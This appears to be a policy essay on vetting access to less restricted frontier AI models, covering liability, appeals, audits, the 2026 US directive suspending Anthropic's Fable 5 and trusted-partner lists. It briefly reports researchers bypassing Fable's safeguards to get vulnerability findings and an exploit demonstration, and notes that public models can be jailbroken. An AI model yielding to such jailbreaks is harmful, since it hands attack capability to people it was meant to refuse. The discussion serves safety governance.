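Unlimited liability gives the firm a strong reason to supervise its staff, but OpenAI can recover only what the firm has. A bank could pay for a hospital's ruined computer network, while a four-person company would go bankrupt and leave OpenAI with the remaining bill. The clause also covers only use that breaks the terms, so if an authorised test accidentally knocked the hospital's systems offline, OpenAI might have no claim on the firm.

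The hospital has not signed these terms, so they can't stop it from suing OpenAI directly. Under the American doctrine of negligent entrustment, a court can hold a supplier liable for giving something dangerous to a person it should have known was likely to misuse it. Courts have not settled whether the doctrine covers access to an AI model. Vetting records would help a careful provider defend itself by showing the certificates and client reports it had checked, but they would hurt a provider that had overlooked an obvious warning in them.

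Removable modules would make some of these cases easier to decide, because the provider's records would show when it turned the virology module on for a customer. With today's programmes, it can be hard to tell whether an attacker needed the less restricted version or could have got the same answers by jailbreaking the public one.

Academic programmes are often less explicit than OpenAI about who pays, and between five and seven of the ten that Lavinda studied did not assign liability. Assigning it would hardly matter for the worst outcomes, because an epidemic would cost far more than a laboratory owns, and probably more than the provider owns. Neither can lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives both too little reason to be careful.

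### What a provider could do on its own

The easiest improvement would be to tell refused applicants which requirement they failed. A reason such as "Your company registration is less than a year old" reveals nothing secret if the rule is already public, and it saves the applicant from guessing. When the refusal rests on a secret fraud signal, the provider could say only that the application failed a security check. An honest firm would then at least know that collecting more certificates won't help.

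A real appeal would send the file to a second reviewer with the power to reverse the decision. Volume shouldn't be an obstacle, since Anthropic received more than 2,000 appeals a day against account bans in the first half of 2026. The cost in safety is more serious. In the earlier invented example, the looser check refused about 500 honest applicants and 9 attackers. Suppose they all appeal, and the second reviewer admits 60% of the honest applicants and 10% of the attackers:

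- 300 more honest applicants get in.
- 0.9 more attackers get in on average, which raises the expected total from 1 to 1.9.

If a wrongful refusal costs $10,000, these appeals are worthwhile only when an admitted attacker causes less than about $3.3 million in harm on average. They therefore seem worthwhile for Defense Access, where the safeguards still block most attacks, but not for a virology module, where a successful appeal should require new evidence or a clear mistake in the first review.

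Published statistics would be easy to add, because Anthropic already reports bans and successful appeals every six months. An internal oversight committee would help outsiders less. Just Security notes that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee doesn't make its decisions public, and applicants could learn nothing from a vetting committee that did the same.

Providers could also commit to their criteria in advance. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) proposed that companies publish their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and not releasing a model. For Astra, OpenAI could have replaced "the right calibration" with a target, such as the share of harmful requests that the model must refuse before Blue customers get the advanced functions. OpenAI had a suitable measure from its jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of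 requests and the previous model refused 59%, but it did not say what figure would be good enough.

An outside audit deals most directly with the problem of secret criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because companies have good reasons to keep some safety details confidential. It proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions. The proposal concerns safety and security, but an auditor with that access could also check whether a provider treats applicants fairly. For example, the auditor could check whether the provider's competitors waited longer for a decision than similar firms that don't compete with it, which no applicant could determine from outside.

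Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company hands over, so a company could leave out its most embarrassing refusals. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

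A provider can adopt all of these measures without a new law, but it can also abandon them. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* suggests a partial remedy. Under existing American law, the FTC can act against a company that publicly commits to a code of conduct and then violates it, because the broken promise deceives the public. A provider that promised every refused applicant a reason and an appeal would therefore take a legal risk if it quietly ignored the promise. It could still withdraw the promise openly when it next released a stronger model.

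## Would a government or an independent body choose better?

A good reason to let a government or an independent body decide who gets the less restricted version of a model is that a provider can't quietly drop a rule that somebody else makes and enforces. The US government took over part of this decision in June 2026. The models involved had classifiers instead of removable modules, but the government likewise had to decide whom to trust.

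### The US restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme that would let a developer:

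- ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it
- choose those trusted partners together with the government.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models the scheme covers, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed 90 days of government access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14 days. The signed order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

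Ten days later, the government used export controls, which are compulsory. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, the government directed it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

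On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had the stronger safeguards. Anthropic knew who its few Mythos customers were, which presumably made them easier to approve.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, but only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the customers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The company said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, but that some risks were uncertain enough to justify a phased release.

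The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days.

### Did the government have a good reason?

The directive cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

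Officials had reason to worry about a jailbreak. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a jailbreak that worked across many tasks could have given the public Mythos's hacking abilities. Waiting for a committee to meet would then have been dangerous. Officials had also been nervous since the spring, when Anthropic warned them how good Mythos was at finding flaws. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for frightening people but conceded that there was "some truth" to the concern.

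The bypass seems to have been minor. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, and said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action.

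Anthropic wanted its product back, and Stamos works for an AI security company, so neither is neutral. But the government is not known to have published any evidence against them. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the government's own testing centre judged both the old and new safeguards on Fable to be extraordinarily strong.

Neither company argued that the government should stay out altogether. Anthropic wants it to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases, since no provider can prevent such jailbreaks. OpenAI accepted the limits on Sol as a temporary step but said that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new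 AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Anthropic trained a new classifier to get Fable back online. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The public therefore got a slightly worse model in exchange for protection against something weaker models could do anyway.

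### What became of the trusted partner list

CNBC reported in July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating access to new models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve AI releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because a government can influence which customers get a model without formally approving its release.

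The big AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public could not learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the reported conditions for including a model.

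The White House's AI vetting framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Developers of open models therefore avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

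In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said trusted partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. A law firm briefing, WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

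CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, the list still had no public criteria. Neither the framework nor the criteria are known to have been published since. Developers can volunteer a model for review, and the June export controls are no longer in force. Most customers apply to the providers, though the US government reviews applications for Anthropic's top tier. A company that wants to become a trusted partner has no published test to prepare for, so it is worse off than a testing firm applying to Anthropic.

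The order did have one good idea about access, which was to tell officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A government has a better reason than a provider to look after such small customers, but it is unclear how many have received a model this way.

### Users outside the United States

Anthropic disabled both models everywhere from 12 to 26 June, so foreign and American customers alike were cut off. Mythos then returned first to American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. A foreign water company that had reorganised its security work around Mythos had done nothing wrong, but it had nobody in Washington to complain to.

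The order also divided people within companies, since a British engineer working in California counted as a foreign national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Such controls would let a provider obey the next directive without cutting off Americans, so only foreign users might lose access.

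Allied governments therefore have a strong argument for predictable access. Their hospitals and power companies face the same attackers as American ones, and they can't plan their defences around a model they might lose without warning. Allies also help make these models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch the directive excluded British users, among others. An ally could reasonably ask for advance notice of a cutoff, a reason for it and a period in which existing defensive work may continue.

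The United States would reply that some emergencies leave no time for notice, and that a promise to every ally is hard to keep if one of them has poor security. A narrower promise could let it suspend access immediately but require it to explain why to the allied government within a few days.

Allies can also try to depend less on the United States. "Tech sovereignty" was a prominent theme at the G7 summit in June, but Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that foreign leaders knew they couldn't rely only on homegrown AI. Still, a vaccine laboratory in France might be better off using a weaker French model for a five-year project if its access to that model is reliable.

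### Three systems that already vet people

Governments and public bodies have long decided who may use dangerous or private material. Three existing systems could serve as templates for controlling access to a virology module, although none was designed for AI.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to share data with researchers whom a national regulator has vetted. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they need the data and can protect it. Their research must concern risks to society, such as threats to elections or public health. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. The platform can object only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and the regulator rules on the objection.

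In the United States, laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. Inspectors check the laboratories' safety and security. The FBI searches records on each person who will have access, looking for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction. The laboratory decides who needs access.

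At the US National Institutes of Health, committees of government staff decide who may use the genetic and health records in the dbGaP database. They compare the proposed research with what the volunteers who provided the data agreed to. The applicant's institution must sign the request and take responsibility for keeping the data secure.

| | EU platform data | US select agents | dbGaP |
|---|---|---|---|
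| Who decides | A national regulator | A federal agency, after an FBI check | A committee of government staff |
| Main evidence | Affiliation, funding, need and data security | Personal records and laboratory inspections | Research plan, consent terms and the institution's signature |
| Appeal | National courts | Written appeal to the responsible department | Usually a revised application |
| Commercial vaccine laboratory wanting a virology module | Probably refused | Approved if already registered | Approved if the project fits the rules |
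| Three-person start-up with no pathogens | Refused | Outside the system | Possible, with a responsible institution |

#### What each would do with a virology module

Under the EU rules, a university vaccine laboratory might qualify, but a vaccine manufacturer would fail the test of commercial independence. That test makes sense for studying a platform's harms but very little sense for making medicines, so a virology scheme would have to drop it. The limit on the company's objections is the part worth copying. Under a similar limit, an AI provider could object that a laboratory's accounts were insecure, but could not refuse it for being a competitor.

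The select agent system would suit a laboratory that already grows a listed virus. The government has inspected its building and the FBI has checked its staff, which is much stronger evidence than a biosafety certificate. If the law let providers confirm a registration, they could approve such a laboratory within days. But many vaccine projects use viruses that aren't on the list, and a start-up that designs vaccines on a computer has no laboratory to inspect.

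The system also shows that a records search can miss a dangerous person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. Congress introduced the present checks after the attacks, and Ivins kept working with anthrax under them for several years.

A committee like dbGaP's would look most closely at the project. It could approve a plan to grow a weakened virus for a live vaccine and question a plan to make the same virus spread more easily. But dbGaP's committees can check a request against what the volunteers consented to, and a virology module has no equivalent. Somebody would first have to write rules about which research is acceptable, and people would disagree about them. The committee would also depend on the institution to supervise its staff, and that supervision failed in the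 UK Biobank cases.

The best scheme for virology would probably combine the FBI's checks on individuals with a committee's review of the project, because a person with a clean record can propose reckless work and a criminal can copy a sensible research plan.

### Would they choose better than a provider?

A government or independent body would usually decide more slowly than the developer. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks, while the EU system allows 16 weeks. A laboratory planning a three-year vaccine project can wait that long, but one responding to a new epidemic can't, so any public scheme would need an emergency route. In June, the government cut off access three days after Fable's launch and took another 18 days to restore it, which suggests that a government can be much quicker to block access than to return it.

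The government's expertise depends heavily on which agency gets the job. The American order deals only with cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a model just because it had a virology module, and the NSA would be an odd choice to judge a vaccine project. Even in cybersecurity, the government has not used all the expertise it has. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the task force left out CISA, the agency that works with power companies and hospitals on their defences. Experts warned that the omission could hamper that work.

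The government's AI testing centre is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The providers can afford many more specialists and know their own models better.

A public body doesn't sell subscriptions or compete with a security start-up, so it avoids those conflicts of interest. But governments have interests of their own. The US government buys AI for its military, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over the use of AI in war. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the June directive, but it makes it harder for an outsider to believe that the decision was purely technical, especially since the government kept its evidence to itself.

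Political pressure is a related danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the commerce secretary about Sol two days before its release, an opportunity that a four-person testing firm does not have. Two former officials say staff at the government's testing centre have been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that politics could alter its findings, although others think closeness to the president might bring it more money. EU law requires the regulators who vet researchers to be independent, which is a better way to decide on individual applicants.

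A national body is also of limited use to applicants from other countries. A British committee can assess a British laboratory more easily than officials in Washington can, but an American provider has no duty to accept its verdict. Despite their faults, providers already handle applications from many countries under one set of rules.

Whether refused applicants can appeal matters more to them than whether a company or a government made the decision. The executive order states that it creates no legally enforceable rights against the government. An applicant left off the trusted partner list may therefore have even less recourse than one refused by Anthropic, who can apply again. A public body would improve on this only if its founding law required it to explain its refusals and allow them to be reviewed.

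### Dividing the work between three bodies

Providers have the most information about how customers use a model, but a public body has less reason to favour a large customer. This suggests splitting the job. An outside body would certify users, the provider would run the model and watch for misuse, and a separate panel would hear appeals.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar separation for the American order. It argues that because the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres that don't rely on AI developers for money would assess the models, and cleared agencies would make the final decision. A federal standards agency would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function they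 perform. In October, senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds also called for federal standards and independent testing, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Independent testing would improve knowledge of the models, but somebody would still have to judge each applicant's case.

For the vaccine laboratory, the divided system could work like this:

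1. The certifier checks the staff, the building and the project, and issues a certificate for virology that lasts a year.
2. The provider confirms the certificate and turns on the virology module. The other modules stay off.
3. The provider monitors use. If it sees something alarming, it turns the module off at once and sends its evidence to the certifier.
4. The laboratory can take a refusal or a suspension to the appeals panel, whose members have clearance to see secret evidence.

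The hardest question is whether the provider must accept the certificate. If it can refuse for any reason, the provider still decides who gets access, and the laboratory has gone through an extra check. But a provider that can never refuse must serve customers it believes are dangerous, and may be sued if it turns out to be right. The EU's approach offers a compromise in which the provider may refuse for a specific security reason, which the panel can examine. The law should also protect a provider that relied on a valid certificate and monitored the customer properly.

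#### What it would cost

The earlier invented example has 10,000 applicants, 500 of whom want virology. Suppose an ordinary review takes five hours at $100 an hour, a laboratory visit costs $10,000 and an appeal takes 20 hours. With the looser check for cybersecurity and the stricter one for virology, the certifier refuses about 584 applicants, and all of them appeal.

| Task | Calculation | Cost |
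|---|---|---|
| Basic reviews | 10,000 × $500 | $5.0 million |
| Laboratory visits | 500 × $10,000 | $5.0 million |
| Appeals | 584 × $2,000 | $1.2 million |
| Total | | $11.2 million |

This total is slightly more than the whole annual budget of the American testing centre, but far less than an epidemic would cost. Who pays matters more than the total. If applicants paid for their own reviews, the three-person start-up would owe $10,500 before it could use the model. A levy on providers would be fairer, as long as the certifier's income didn't depend on how many applicants it approved.

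#### What could still go wrong

A shared certifier would save honest customers from applying to every provider separately, but a customer it wrongly refused would be shut out of all of them. Suppose two providers each wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants and approve 10% of attackers, and their mistakes are independent. An honest applicant who tries both has a 0.25% chance of being refused twice, while an attacker has a 19% chance of getting into at least one. A single certifier with the same error rates would shut 5% of honest applicants out of both providers and let 10% of attackers into both. The differences would be smaller in practice because real providers use similar evidence, but centralised vetting still makes a good appeals panel more important.

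Dishonest employees, stolen accounts and gaps in monitoring would remain problems, as they are under today's programmes. Secret evidence would too, because applicants can't answer accusations they aren't allowed to read. The panel could read the evidence for them, but this protects applicants only if its members are willing to overrule security officials.

Finally, a government could bypass the arrangement. A certificate would not have kept Mythos running on 12 June, because the directive went to Anthropic, which had to obey it. Removable modules might have limited the disruption, since the government could have demanded that only the cybersecurity module be switched off. To protect certified users from a mistaken order, lawmakers would have to let the appeals panel review government suspensions too, and require officials to show the panel their evidence within days.
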